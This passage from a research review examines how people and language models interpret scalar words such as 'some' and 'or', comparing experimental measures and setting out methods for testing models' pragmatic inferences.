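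Huang and Snedeker returned to the disagreement in 2018 and varied pronunciation and number words separately. Pronunciation had no reliable effect, but using numbers in some of the instructions did. When no instructions use numbers, listeners can predict how a speaker would describe each person, and might think of one girl as "the girl with some of the balls" before the instruction starts. When they hear "summa", they can match it to their own description without inferring "not all". In a related task, speakers also described the pictures more consistently when the setting made the descriptions predictable.

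Grodner and colleagues had anticipated this objection. If listeners had been learning the labels, the early preference should have grown during the experiment, but it was slightly stronger in the first half. Grodner and colleagues, like Degen and Tanenhaus, explain the effect of numbers differently. With only two socks in view, "two" is a better description than "some", so a listener who has been hearing numbers finds "some" an odd choice and takes longer to interpret it. However, when Huang and Snedeker's participants had a story as context, they did not rate "some" as less natural in the sessions with numbers, which counts against this explanation.

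Degen and Tanenhaus tested how alternatives to "some" affect its interpretation. They used a two-colour version of their gumball machine and tracked people's eyes as they heard sentences such as "You got some of the blue gumballs." People interpreted "some" as quickly as "all" when those were the only quantity words in the experiment, but more slowly when other sentences used "two", "three", "four" and "five". Degen and Tanenhaus take this as support for their constraint-based view.

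The dispute about labels is unresolved, but both explanations count against a default triggered by the word alone, because such a default should arise equally fast whether or not someone said "two of the socks" a minute earlier. The results also undermine any claim that implicatures are always slow, and with it the strict Literal-First hypothesis, unless the fast responses bypassed the inference.

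### A forced choice in Mandarin

A preliminary result from 2025 suggests the opposite for "some". The experimenters had native Mandarin speakers complete dialogues containing scalar words, in contexts that supported the enriched reading, supported the literal one or were neutral, and recorded their choices and response times. They compared the default and context-driven accounts with a third, the philosopher Kent Bach's standardization model. On this model, people have used an expression in its enriched sense so often that listeners no longer need to work that sense out from the literal meaning, although they still could.

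The default account fit the data best for "some/all" and "or/and", while standardization fit best for "hot/scalding" and "good/excellent". Like the true-or-false experiments, this one timed a finished decision, so the times include reading and comparing the options as well as interpreting the scalar word. The results are not enough to overturn the evidence from eye and mouse movements, but they are a reason to report results for each scalar word separately and to be careful about assuming that a result in English holds for a model tested in another language.

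### Which measures carry over to a model

The contrast between contexts is the easiest part of this work to repeat with a language model. An experimenter can give the model each of Mary's two questions, keep John's answer the same and compare the enrichment rates. The experimenter can also reuse a sentence-completion task directly. Before their eye-tracking experiment, Huang and Snedeker had twelve other people hear the instruction without its last word. After "some of the", all twelve named the objects that the girl had only some of. A model can complete the same sentence from a written description of the scene, or the experimenter can compare the probabilities it assigns to "socks" and "soccer balls". Either measure shows which reading the model favours at that point, but not how long it took to reach that reading.

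Response time has no direct counterpart in a language model, and the seconds a user waits depend largely on the hardware. Surprisal at the word "some" is a poor substitute for reading time, for the same reason that it could not show how a model interpreted the word in Cho and Kim's experiment. Surprisal at "the rest" is more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 6 bits after Mary's question about the cleaning and 4 bits after her question about all the relatives. The two-bit difference could come from the implicature or just from the mention of "all his relatives", an objection that the original reading experiment left open. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can replace "some" with "only some", which guarantees in both contexts that some relatives are left over. If the difference then shrinks to half a bit, the other 1.5 bits may be due to the implicature.

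Adding distracting text to a model's prompt is a loose substitute for having people remember dot patterns. Psychologists had independent evidence that remembering the harder patterns occupies working memory, but an irrelevant paragraph may not use up any comparable resource in a model, and it may also change the context. The length of a thinking trace is no better as a substitute for effort unless the experimenter controls it, because training also affects how much a model writes.

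| Measure in people | Nearest counterpart in a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of enriched answers | Share of enriched answers over repeated runs | Directly |
| Change in that share between contexts | The same change, with the scalar sentence held constant | Directly |
| Completion of an unfinished sentence | The model's completion, or the probabilities of the possible endings | Directly, but shows nothing about speed |
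| Other quantity words used in the experiment | Other quantity words used earlier in the prompt | The manipulation carries over, but its effect on speed does not |
| Response time | None; thinking length is a stand-in | Does not carry over |
| Response deadline | A limit on thinking before the answer | Stand-in; fewer tokens are not the same as less time |
| Memory load | Distracting text or a second task in the prompt | Stand-in; it may change the context without using a limited resource |
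| Reading time at "some" | Surprisal of "some" | Poor stand-in; it measures how expected the word is |
| Reading time at "the rest" | Surprisal of "the rest", compared with an "only some" version | Usable stand-in for whether "not all" is already available |
| Eye movements during a sentence | Probability of each referent after each successive word | Partial; it gives an order in words, not in milliseconds |
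| Mouse path towards an answer | Forced answers at successive points in a thinking trace | Stand-in; stopping the trace may itself affect the answer |

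## Choosing the sentences, the question and the measure

People enrich "some" far more often than most other scalar words, so a result for "some" may not hold for "warm" or "start". This limits the easiest test of a model for default enrichment, which is to give it a hundred sentences with "some" and count the enriched answers. Most experiments on people are limited in much the same way. *Quantity matters* (Van Tiel, 2014) lists the scalar words in a representative sample of earlier experiments, and almost all of them are "some" or "or".

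### How much people's rates vary

In *Scalar diversity* (2016), van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues tested 43 pairs of words, each with a weaker and a stronger member. Participants read a short statement, such as "John says: She is intelligent", and answered yes or no to the question "Would you conclude from this that, according to John, she is not brilliant?" The first experiment used bland statements, with pronouns instead of nouns. The second used fuller ones, such as "This student is intelligent." The table gives the percentage of enriched answers for ten of the pairs.

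| Weaker / stronger word | Bland statement | Fuller statement |
|---|---|---|
| sometimes / always | 100 | 86 |
| some / all | 96 | 89 |
| possible / certain | 92 | 93 |
| warm / hot | 75 | 64 |
| like / love | 50 | 25 |
| good / excellent | 37 | 32 |
| believe / know | 21 | 61 |
| start / finish | 21 | 21 |
| funny / hilarious | 4 | 29 |
| tired / exhausted | 4 | 14 |

Rates were higher when the stronger word marked the end of its scale, as "always" does for frequency, than when it was only further along, as "hilarious" is compared with "funny". Van Tiel suggests that this affects how sure a speaker can be that the stronger word applies. A speaker can easily tell whether someone solved all the problems or only some, but telling an intelligent person from a brilliant one is harder, so a speaker who says "intelligent" may be unsure about "brilliant".

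The rates in the two experiments correlated at 0.91, and only "believe" and "funny" changed reliably. The human rate for a pair is therefore a fair guide to the rate for new sentences with the same pair, although it can be off by 40 points, as it was for "believe".

These differences are hard to reconcile with the view that every scalar word carries its implicature by default unless something blocks it, because nothing in "She is funny" blocks "not hilarious". A few words, such as "some", could still carry their implicatures by default. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, tested this narrower claim on 1,363 uses of "some" from recorded telephone conversations. Participants saw each sentence with up to ten preceding utterances and rated, from 1 to 7, how similar its meaning was to that of a version with "but not all" inserted after "some".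 If the speaker already meant "not all", adding it should change little, so a high rating indicates a strong implicature.

The average rating was 3.9. Only 44.7% of the ratings were above the midpoint, and the lowest rating was more common than the highest (19% against 14.7%). "I like some country music" averaged 6.9 and "That would take some planning" 1.4. A defender of defaults could reply that "some planning" does not compete with "all planning", and Degen accepts that some low ratings may reflect how odd the longer sentence sounds. But many ordinary sentences fell in between, such as one speaker's remark that something would help people "to appreciate some of the things that we have here", which averaged 4.0. The ratings also depended on features of the sentence, including the phrase "some of", and a default triggered by the word "some" alone doesn't explain that.

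A test on a model therefore needs as much variety in its sentences with "some" as in its list of scalar words. A hundred variations on "Some of the students passed" would all come from the high end of Degen's range.

### Predicting the rates from expected alternatives

In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) look for one explanation of both kinds of variation. They propose that the more a listener expects a stronger word as an alternative to the word she heard, the more likely she is to rule it out. If "all" is an obvious contrast to "some" in a given sentence, the speaker probably considered it and had a reason not to use it.

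They estimated these expectations with language models. They turned "I like some country music" into "I like some, but not all, country music", hid the word "all" and computed its surprisal under BERT. The less surprising "all" was, the stronger the implicature in Degen's ratings, with a correlation of −0.40. For other scalar words, they used GPT-2 and sentences such as "The elephant is big, but not enormous". They compared the surprisal of the last word with how often people drew the implicature in four earlier studies, which covered 148 pairs in all. Surprisal predicted these rates in only one of the four studies, Ronai and Xiang (2022), where the correlation was −0.36.

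The likely reason is that a listener who hears "big" expects a contrast with something like "very big" and doesn't care whether the word for it is "enormous" or "huge". GPT-2 considered "huge" the most probable ending. Hu and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities of many candidate words, giving more weight to those closer in meaning to the stronger word $s$ that the people had judged:

$$-\log\left(\frac{\sum_{a} P(a)\,\mathrm{sim}(s,a)}{\sum_{a}\mathrm{sim}(s,a)}\right)$$

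Here $P(a)$ is the probability of candidate $a$ in the sentence and $\mathrm{sim}(s,a)$ is its similarity to $s$. Suppose $s$ is "enormous", with probability 0.01, and the only other candidate is "huge", with probability 0.20 and similarity 0.8. The weighted average is (0.01 + 0.16)/1.8, or about 0.094, which gives a surprisal of 3.4 bits for the idea, compared with 6.6 bits for the word "enormous" alone.

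With this measure, the correlation for "some" was −0.43, and for three of the four other data sets it was between −0.34 and −0.42. For the ratings by van Tiel and colleagues it was only −0.17 and not significant, perhaps because that data set had the fewest participants and the fewest judgments per item. A correlation of −0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation, so expectations about alternatives leave most of scalar diversity unexplained.

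This study used language models to predict what people infer. It did not test whether BERT or GPT-2 draws the inference itself, and a model can predict alternatives well without drawing the inference.

### How far models reproduce the human differences

OpenAI's 2023 version of GPT-4 appears to have been such a model. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) found that it was among the best of eight models at recognizing which adjectives belong on the same scale and which of two is stronger. They then gave it 152 yes/no questions about adjectives, each of which roughly 40 people had answered, and it said no to at least 90% of them. When they let it answer freely about "It is likely", it replied that "likely" does not explicitly rule out certainty. That is logically correct, but most people had inferred "not certain".

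Lin and colleagues counted an item as "yes" if at least half of the people had drawn the inference. By that rule 115 of the 152 items were "no", so a program that always answered no would have been right 76% of the time. To avoid rewarding such a program, they used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the two answers equal weight however often each occurs. GPT-4 averaged 0.70, and Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller Google model, averaged 0.82. A simple statistical model based on Hu and colleagues' surprisal measures reached 0.71. The cut at one half also discards the differences in degree that make scalar diversity interesting, since an item where 52% of people drew the inference counts the same as one where 98% did.

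Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the gradation and compared several ways of measuring it. Cho started from 60 scalar pairs that Ronai and Xiang had used in later work. GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each pair, 6,000 in all, and Cho matched each sentence with two candidate conclusions. For "The movie is good", the enriched conclusion was "The movie is not excellent" and the other was "The movie is excellent". Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment is more informative about methods than about current assistants.

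The direct measure compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two candidates as continuations of the sentence. The other measures asked the model a question in three wordings: a plain "Can you conclude from ... that ...?", the same question preceded by "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a version that put the candidate conclusion before the question. In Experiment A, the model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no, and Cho checked whether "yes" was more probable for the enriched candidate than for the other. In Experiment B, the model saw both candidates and chose 1 or 2.

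Questions almost always produced higher rates of enrichment than direct probabilities did, and Experiment B produced higher rates than Experiment A. Qwen2 showed the widest gap between the two measures, with very low rates on the direct measure and rates near 100% on questions in several conditions of Experiment B. No wording consistently produced higher rates than the others. Larger Flan-T5 models generally had higher rates on questions than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference in Qwen2. Across items, the two measures correlated only weakly, typically between 0.10 and 0.25, never above 0.27, and sometimes negatively.

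The measure also determined whether a model showed any scalar diversity. Cho ordered the 60 pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and calculated the slope of each model's rates across that order, where zero means that the model treats all the pairs alike. With Qwen2, most slopes in Experiment A were between −1.2 and −2.3, but in Experiment B eight of the nine were zero or nearly so. A nonzero slope shows that a model distinguishes between the pairs, but Cho does not report the pair-by-pair correlation with human rates needed to show that it distinguishes them as people do.

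The near-perfect rates in Experiment B are probably weak evidence about implicature. The enriched candidate was always option 1, so a model that picked the first option every time would score 100% and have a slope of exactly zero. The two options also leave out the literal reading. Someone who takes "good" to mean "good and possibly excellent" can't conclude whether the movie is excellent, but has to pick an answer anyway. The scoring also treats the enriched answer as accurate for every pair, including those that people seldom enrich. By the human standard, a model at 100% for all 60 pairs over-interprets badly. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object to this habit of assuming a single correct interpretation where people differ.

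### Probabilities or answers

Cho took the comparison of measures from Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), which deals mainly with grammar and plausibility. A researcher can check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Across six models, measuring probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking questions, and the two methods agreed less the further a question departed from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that fails when questioned may still have the knowledge.

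In grammar, the better measure is the one that gives the right answer more often, but for implicature, a measure that gives more enriched answers is not necessarily better. Cho's direct measure can also be low when the implicature is strong. The probability of "The movie is not excellent" after "The movie is good" reflects how often people would write that next, and people may seldom state what a reader would infer anyway.

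The choice should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is about how an assistant will respond to its user, the experimenter should ask the assistant. If it is about a base model, which may not follow instructions well, probabilities are often better, but she should measure them at a point where the reading makes a difference, such as "the rest" in the previous section. Probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so there she can use the enrichment rate over repeated runs instead.

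### What the question suggests

The question "Is it true?" encourages a literal reading, as in the earlier example of model C. Doran and colleagues used questions of this kind in an experiment that van Tiel discusses. In one item, Irene asks how much of the birthday cake Gus ate, Sam answers "most of it", and participants also read, in a line marked as fact, that Gus ate the whole cake. People rejected such answers as false 32% of the time for quantity expressions and 17% for adjectives. When van Tiel asked people what they would conclude about the speaker's view, they drew the implicature 76% of the time for grammatical words such as "some" and "may", and 40% for adjectives, main verbs and similar words.

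The two studies used different sentences and different people, so the question may not account for the whole gap, though earlier comparisons had found a difference in the same direction. In both studies, the first group of words had about twice the rate of the second. This suggests that the question mainly raises or lowers the rates overall and leaves much of their order unchanged. A claim that a model enriches "some" more often than "warm" is therefore safer than a claim that it enriches "some" 76% of the time.

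The question "What did the speaker mean?" favours the enriched reading because it prompts the model to look beyond the words. "Would you conclude that not all of them passed?" favours it more strongly, because it supplies the alternative that listeners are supposed to think of themselves. Doran and colleagues found that mentioning neighbouring words on the scale in the conversation raised the rate of implicatures for adjectives but not for quantity words. Questions with negated adjectives can also be misread. "Not brilliant" can suggest "rather dim", and someone who understands it that way will reject the conclusion even if she did infer that the speaker meant something short of "brilliant". Van Tiel gives reasons to think that this did not create the differences between words, but it could still lower the rate for a particular word.

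A model can also favour one answer to yes/no questions regardless of content. For models whose answer probabilities are available, Lin and colleagues corrected for this by asking the same question with blanks in place of the statements and adjusting the probabilities until neither answer had an advantage. A simpler check works with any model. After "Some of the tests passed", the experimenter asks in one conversation "Would you conclude that not all of them passed?" and in another "Could all of them have passed?" The enriched answer is yes to the first and no to the second. If a model says yes to each question 80% of the time, its enrichment rate is 80% on the first and 20% on the second, and neither rate measures how it interprets "some". Newer models also show such effects. A later section describes a change of answer format that reversed a result in Claude models.

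Control sentences show whether a model can do the task. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) used them in a written version of a game that other researchers had played with people. Three open boxes contain coloured balls, and a closed mystery box has the same contents as one of the three. Suppose each open box contains a yellow ball and none contains a blue one. A character says "It is possible that the mystery box contains either a yellow ball or a blue ball." This is literally true, because a yellow ball is possible. But people usually take such a sentence to mean that each colour is possible, which is false here. The model judged the sentence "good" or "bad", with the two options in random order.

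People draw this inference, and two others that involve "or", more readily than the scalar implicature from "possible" to "not certain". The best models mostly reproduced the difference. But these models also made many mistakes on control sentences, which were plainly true or false. The five most accurate got between 53% and 94% of the controls right, depending on the study, while people averaged 89% to 95%. The original experiments excluded participants who scored below 70% or 80%, and the same thresholds would exclude ten of the fifteen model results.

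Results also differed between inferences from the same word. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, matched human answers almost perfectly on two of the inferences from "or" but not at all on the one about possible colours. Part of the good fit may come from including the control sentences in the calculation, because a model can resemble people on those just by accepting true sentences and rejecting false ones.

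### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well a model tells two kinds of case apart from how readily it gives the enriched answer in general. The experimenter first selects contexts in which people usually draw the inference and contexts in which they usually don't. An enriched answer in a supporting context is a hit, and an enriched answer in a non-supporting one is a false alarm. Write $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate. The two measures are

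$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The analysis assumes that support for the enriched reading varies from sentence to sentence, and that the model answers "enriched" whenever the support exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the average support in the two kinds of context. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold, which is negative when the model leans towards enriching and positive when it leans towards the literal reading.

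Suppose one model gives the enriched reading in 80% of its answers in supporting contexts and 60% in the others. Since $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.60)$ is 0.25, its $d'$ is 0.59 and its $c$ is −0.55. A second invented model gives the enriched reading in 60% of its answers in supporting contexts and 10% in the others. Since $z(0.10)$ is −1.28, its $d'$ is 1.53 and its $c$ is 0.51.

| | First model | Second model |
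|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms | 60% | 10% |
| Enrichment rate over both contexts | 70% | 35% |
| $d'$ (discrimination) | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| $c$ (criterion) | −0.55 | 0.51 |

The first model enriches twice as often overall and has more hits, so a test that used only supporting contexts would rank it higher. But it gets those hits largely by enriching almost everything. If its threshold were raised until its false alarms fell to 10%, its hits would fall to about 24%, compared with the second model's 60% at the same false-alarm rate. The second model uses the context better but has a higher threshold for enriching. With 100 independent answers per context, the 95% intervals for $d'$ are roughly 0.2 to 1.0 and 1.1 to 2.0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

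Rates of 0% or 100% need adjusting because $z$ is infinite there. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of enriched answers and 1 to each total. The numbers also depend on how the experimenter sorted the contexts, so she needs human rates to sort them. A high $d'$ doesn't show which account is right, because a model that enriches and then cancels can give the same answers as one that never enriches. It could also come from a prior belief, a possibility that a later section shows how to rule out.

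If human rates are spread evenly between low and high, splitting the items into two groups discards information. The experimenter can instead report the correlation between the model's rates and people's, and the average gap between them. Both are necessary. If the model's rates on three sentences are 50%, 70% and 90% and people's are 10%, 30% and 50%, the correlation is perfect, but the model draws the implicature 40 percentage points more often than people do on each sentence.

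### A checklist

- Write fresh sentences, with several scalar words and varied uses of "some". Published items may be in a model's training data, as Lin and colleagues warn about some of their own test materials.
- Collect human rates for the same sentences, in the same contexts and with the same question. With 10 people per sentence, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points either way, and with 40 people about 15.
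- Shuffle the order of the answer options, and include a literal option such as "some and possibly all". Hu and Levy ran each comparison of two sentences in both orders and averaged the results.
- Use at least two question formats, one of them with the enriched answer as "no", and report each separately before averaging anything.

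## Changing the conversation around the sentence

An experimenter can test whether context affects a model's reading of "some" by keeping the sentence fixed, changing the conversation around it and comparing the enrichment rates. If people's rate changes between two contexts and the model's does not, the model is not using the context as people do, which counts against the context-driven account. A change in the model's rate is harder to interpret, since the model may have drawn the inference by default and then withdrawn it.

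### Telling ChatGPT to be literal

In 2023, researchers took three experiments originally run on people and repeated them on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had released that February. The model is long out of date, so its answers are only of historical interest, but the experiments are a good guide to what this kind of test can establish.

One experiment changed only the instruction. It used 44 dialogues by Doran and colleagues in which Sam gives Irene an answer that is literally true but misleading. Only some depended on a scalar word. Others relied on inferences such as the one from "She walked into the bathroom. The window was open" to the window being in the bathroom. When Doran and colleagues asked people whether what Sam said was true, 50% of the answers were "false", which counts as the enriched reading. When the question was whether it was *literally* true, 44% were. ChatGPT answered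 "false" 81% of the time to the first question and 78% to the second.

The three-point drop was not statistically significant, but the data do not support the researchers' strong conclusion that ChatGPT could not suppress implicatures even when told to. The 95% interval for the effect of the instruction ran from −0.90 to 0.63. If those figures are in log odds, as is usual for this kind of analysis, the small human drop is about −0.24, well inside the interval. ChatGPT may have responded to the word "literally" as much as people did.

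The difference in overall level is clearer. ChatGPT gave the enriched answer about 30 percentage points more often than people did, which is over-interpretation by the definition used here. However, the enriched answer was "false" in every critical dialogue, so a general tendency to answer "false" would have produced the same rates.

In a stronger manipulation, Doran and colleagues also had participants answer on behalf of "Literal Lucy", a character who takes everything literally. Ward, Doran and colleagues (2009) used Lucy in *On the Non-Unified Nature of Scalar Implicature* to show that people's readings depend on the type of scale and the context. ChatGPT kept failing a preliminary check for this condition, so the researchers testing it dropped the condition, as they had planned to do if it failed.

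### "Or" as an answer to two questions

Another of the experiments comes from a Dutch dissertation, *Scalar Implicatures or Focus* (Zondervan, 2010). In its stories, the last question determines whether a scalar word is part of the new information in the answer, which linguists call the focus. In one story, Julie and Karin search a beach. Julie finds a crab and then a starfish, and Karin finds nothing. In one version, their mother asks what kind of marine animals Julie found, and in the other she asks who found a crab or a starfish. In both, Karin answers that Julie found a crab or a starfish.

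Julie found both, so the answer is true if "or" allows "both" and false if it implies "not both". After the "what" question, the mother wants to know whether Julie found a crab, a starfish or both, while after the "who" question she only needs a name. Zondervan's 46 participants judged the answer false 67% of the time after "what" and 41% after "who".

These averages understate the effect of the question, because each participant saw stories of both types and tended to stick with an earlier answer. On the first critical story alone, the rates were 61% and 26%. Zondervan cites a similar carry-over effect found by Ira Noveck and colleagues. In that work, 31% of people enriched "or" inside a question when the questions came first, but 81% did so after judging statements with "or".

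Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Half of them (23) enriched more often after "what", and only three enriched less often. Of the other 20, eight always enriched and twelve never did.

ChatGPT read English versions of the stories in 200 conversations, each with six critical stories and fourteen others. It judged the answer false in one of the 600 critical stories after "what" and two of the 600 after "who". It said "false" in 1,394 of the 1,400 cases where the answer really was false, so an inability to say "false" cannot explain the result. Carry-over cannot explain it either, because with only three "false" answers to critical stories, ChatGPT must have answered "true" to the first critical story in at least 197 of the 200 conversations.

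Zondervan points out a weakness in the stories that would matter for a model with less extreme rates. The "who" question contains the words "a crab or a starfish", and "or" in a question normally allows "both". A reader could carry that meaning over to the answer without considering what the mother wants to know. To avoid repeating the words, Zondervan ran a follow-up with spoken sentences, in which stress marked the new information and nobody asked an explicit question.

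### "Some people hated your poem"

The remaining experiment concerned politeness. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students to imagine that they belonged to a poetry club whose five other members had discussed their poem in their absence. One member then told them either "Some people loved your poem" or "Some people hated your poem." Asked whether it was possible that everyone loved the poem, 83% said no, but only 58% said no when asked whether it was possible that everyone hated it. Bonnefon and colleagues explain that a speaker who knows that everyone hated the poem might say "some" to spare the listener's feelings.

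They also considered that "not all" might be irrelevant, since a poet who learns that some people hated her poem may not care whether the rest did too. To test this, they gave 120 other students stories about a disliked chili or a badly organized trip, and varied whether the listener or a stranger was responsible for it. The students rated from 1 to 10 how likely the speaker was to say "some" if she knew that all six people felt that way. When the listener was responsible, the average rose from 4.1 for "loved" to 5.6 for "hated". When a stranger was responsible, it rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, which could be due to chance. The listener had a practical decision to make in both cases, so irrelevance should have raised the ratings in both.

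ChatGPT answered "no" in all 198 conversations with each version. But the 396 answers concern only two stories, one about a poem and one about a recipe, so they are weaker evidence that politeness made no difference than their number suggests. The enriched answer was also always "no", so ChatGPT might have answered "no" to any question about whether *everyone* did something. A practice question whose answer was "yes" is some evidence against this, but the experimenters did not ask about the stories in a form that made "yes" the enriched answer.

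Most of the students did not respond to politeness either. Thirty of the 53 said "no" to both questions and eight said "yes" to both. The human effect comes from the other fifteen, of whom fourteen said "no" only about "loved" and one said "no" only about "hated". A single conversation with ChatGPT therefore looks like the most common human pattern. ChatGPT differs from people in that all 198 of its conversations followed that pattern.

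What a "yes" to this question means is also open to dispute. *Believing What You're Told* (Mazzarella, Trouche et al., 2018) distinguishes understanding an utterance from deciding whether to believe it. A student who hears that some members hated the poem might understand the speaker to mean that not all of them did, but suspect that they all did and that the speaker is being kind. Politeness then changes what she believes but not how she interprets "some". Experimenters who want to measure interpretation should therefore ask what the speaker meant, and ask separately what could be true.

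A more recent experiment on politeness, *When Do LLMs Say “Some”?* (2026), mostly tested how models choose and judge words. Mandarin speakers and three models, GPT-4o and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, completed sentences with one of seven quantity words and judged how acceptable various statements were. When the news was unwelcome, people used and accepted "some" more often even though "all" was true, and they became much less willing to accept the blunt statement with "all". The models generally accepted the polite "some" but did not reliably rate the blunt "all" lower. So by 2026 some models responded to politeness, at least in this task, but a model can learn that "some" is tactful without learning to doubt the inference to "not all" when a speaker is being tactful.

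### Why the two words went in opposite directions

| What changed | People | ChatGPT, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "True" became "literally true" | 50% → 44% | 81% → 78% |
| "Or" moved from new to old information | 67% → 41% | 0.2% → 0.3% |
| "Some people loved" became "some people hated" | 83% → 58% | 100% → 100% |

In the last two rows, ChatGPT always enriched "some" and almost never enriched "or". Neither a general default nor a general habit of reading scalar words literally explains this difference, since either would have pushed both rates in the same direction. The researchers suggest that models lean towards enriched readings because they learn mostly from ordinary, non-literal language, but they concede that this does not explain "or".

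They asked different questions about the two words, which may explain part of the contrast. For "or" they asked whether an answer was true, which encourages a literal reading, and for "some" they asked what was possible given what the speaker had said. The question about truth cannot be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT answered "false" to most of Sam's misleading statements when asked nearly the same question. But without a version of the experiment that swaps the two questions, we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the words themselves.

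Rates this close to 0% and 100% can also hide an effect of context. Suppose the probability that ChatGPT answers "yes" rises from one in 100,000 for "loved" to one in 1,000 for "hated". That would be a hundredfold increase, yet 198 conversations would usually contain no "yes". A user wouldn't notice the increase, but it matters for the theoretical question, so an experimenter with access to the model's probabilities should compare those as well as the answers.

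The pattern has not lasted. Kou and colleagues found in 2026 that thinking makes reasoning models more likely to read both words literally, so results for "some" in early ChatGPT are a poor guide to current models.

### Questions with "all" and "any"

*Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature* (Yang, Minai and Fiorentino, 2018) compared the two kinds of question in an experiment with 64 English speakers. In one illustrated story, a character cuts all four of her steaks. Another character asks her either "Have you cut all the steaks?" or "Have you cut any steaks?", and she replies "I cut some steaks." Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the reply matched what had happened. They gave lower ratings after the "all" question, as expected if that question led them to interpret "some" as "not all".

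The question with "all" might lower the ratings for some other reason, so Yang and colleagues included replies with "only some", which means "not all" after either question. The question had no significant effect on those ratings. This is the right control, but its result is too imprecise to settle much. The estimated effect was 0.60 for "some", with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.13 for "only some", with a standard error of 0.85, so the effect on "only some" could be as large as the effect on "some". An experimenter testing a model can get a more precise estimate, because extra answers are easy to collect.

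Cho and Kim adapted this design for their surprisal test, which they used to class BERT as a default model and GPT-2 as a context-driven one. GPT-2's median surprisal was 0.24 bits lower after "any", which means the measured token was about 18% more probable there.

Cho and Kim interpret the higher surprisal as a sign of extra processing difficulty, and say that Yang and colleagues likewise found that people make more effort after "all". But Yang and colleagues did not measure how hard the replies were to process, and they let participants take as long as they liked over the ratings. They found that people with better working memory and attention, and people with fewer autistic traits on a questionnaire, distinguished more sharply between the two questions. This suggests that using the context takes mental resources, but not that a reply to an "all" question is harder to process than a reply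 to an "any" question.

The surprisal measure could also depend on how GPT-2 continues a dialogue. As Cho and Kim describe the procedure, they gave GPT-2 the question and the answer together and took the probability of the next token, which would come after the sentence with "some". They also had no version with "only some". If the 0.24-bit difference remained in that version, an implicature that arises after only one of the questions could not explain it.

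Adding a question had a clearer effect on a newer model. In *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?*, Cho and Maeng (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on modified numbers such as "at least three", which can suggest that the speaker does not know the exact number. With only a picture as context, all three models relied largely on literal meaning. When Cho and Maeng also varied the question under discussion, Claude's inferences became more like people's. This inference differs from "not all", but the result shows that one model can be sensitive to context where others, given the same materials, are less so.

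### ChatGPT 5.2 and the small house

Ginige Batlle and Rohde (2026) make the comparison closest to this report's question in *Expectations in implicatures*. They gave the same dialogues to 35 people and, in 59 separate runs, to ChatGPT 5.2. In a scalar dialogue, Jeanne asks either "Toby's house is tiny, right?" or "Have you been to Toby's house?", and Manu replies "It's small." The participant then answers "Could Manu be conveying that Toby's house is tiny?" Answering "no" counts as enriching "small" to mean "small but not tiny". Only the first of Jeanne's questions introduces the stronger word, "tiny", before Manu replies.

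Other dialogues tested manner implicatures, which arise from odd phrasing. In one, Ethan is asked either whether John's haircut is any good or whether anything is new with John. He replies that the haircut looks "like someone went to his head with electric-powered cutting implements". Answering yes to "Could Ethan be conveying that John's haircut looks bad?" counts as enriched.

Both people and ChatGPT enriched more often when the preceding question made a relevant alternative available, and both enriched manner dialogues more often than scalar ones. But while context shifted people's answers by similar amounts for the two kinds of implicature, it shifted ChatGPT's sharply for manner and comparatively little for scalar words. This is a three-way interaction between context, the kind of implicature, and whether a person or ChatGPT was answering.

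Ginige Batlle and Rohde conclude that people fit the context-driven account, while ChatGPT relies on surface cues in a way that resembles the default account. A scalar word would be enough of a cue by itself, and the model would need cues from the conversation only when there is no scalar word.

A stable rate supports that reading only if the rate is high, as it was for the invented model A. If ChatGPT rarely took "small" to exclude "tiny", whatever Jeanne had said, it would be more like model C. In the reported results, ChatGPT enriched scalar dialogues less often than manner ones. This gives some reason to doubt that the scalar rate was high, but doesn't establish that it was low.

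The answer format also complicates the comparison. Ginige Batlle and Rohde made "yes" the enriched answer for manner and "no" the enriched answer for scalar words, so that neither answer always meant enrichment. They acknowledge that the difference between the two kinds may be a by-product of this method. A participant inclined to answer "yes" to questions beginning with "Could" would appear to enrich manner dialogues often and scalar ones rarely. If ChatGPT had a strong bias of this kind, its scalar rate could be so low that context could barely reduce it further. Researchers could address this by asking two questions about each dialogue, one where "yes" is the enriched answer and one where "no" is, for example by adding "Is Manu saying that the house is not as small as that?"

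The scalar dialogues have two other weaknesses. "It's small" can express agreement with someone who has just called a house tiny, so the context meant to support the implicature can also support a "yes". The final question also contains the word "tiny" in both versions, so the stronger word is in the model's input before it answers, even after "Have you been to Toby's house?" Both weaknesses would make context appear to matter less, but they apply to people as well, and people's answers still shifted with context.

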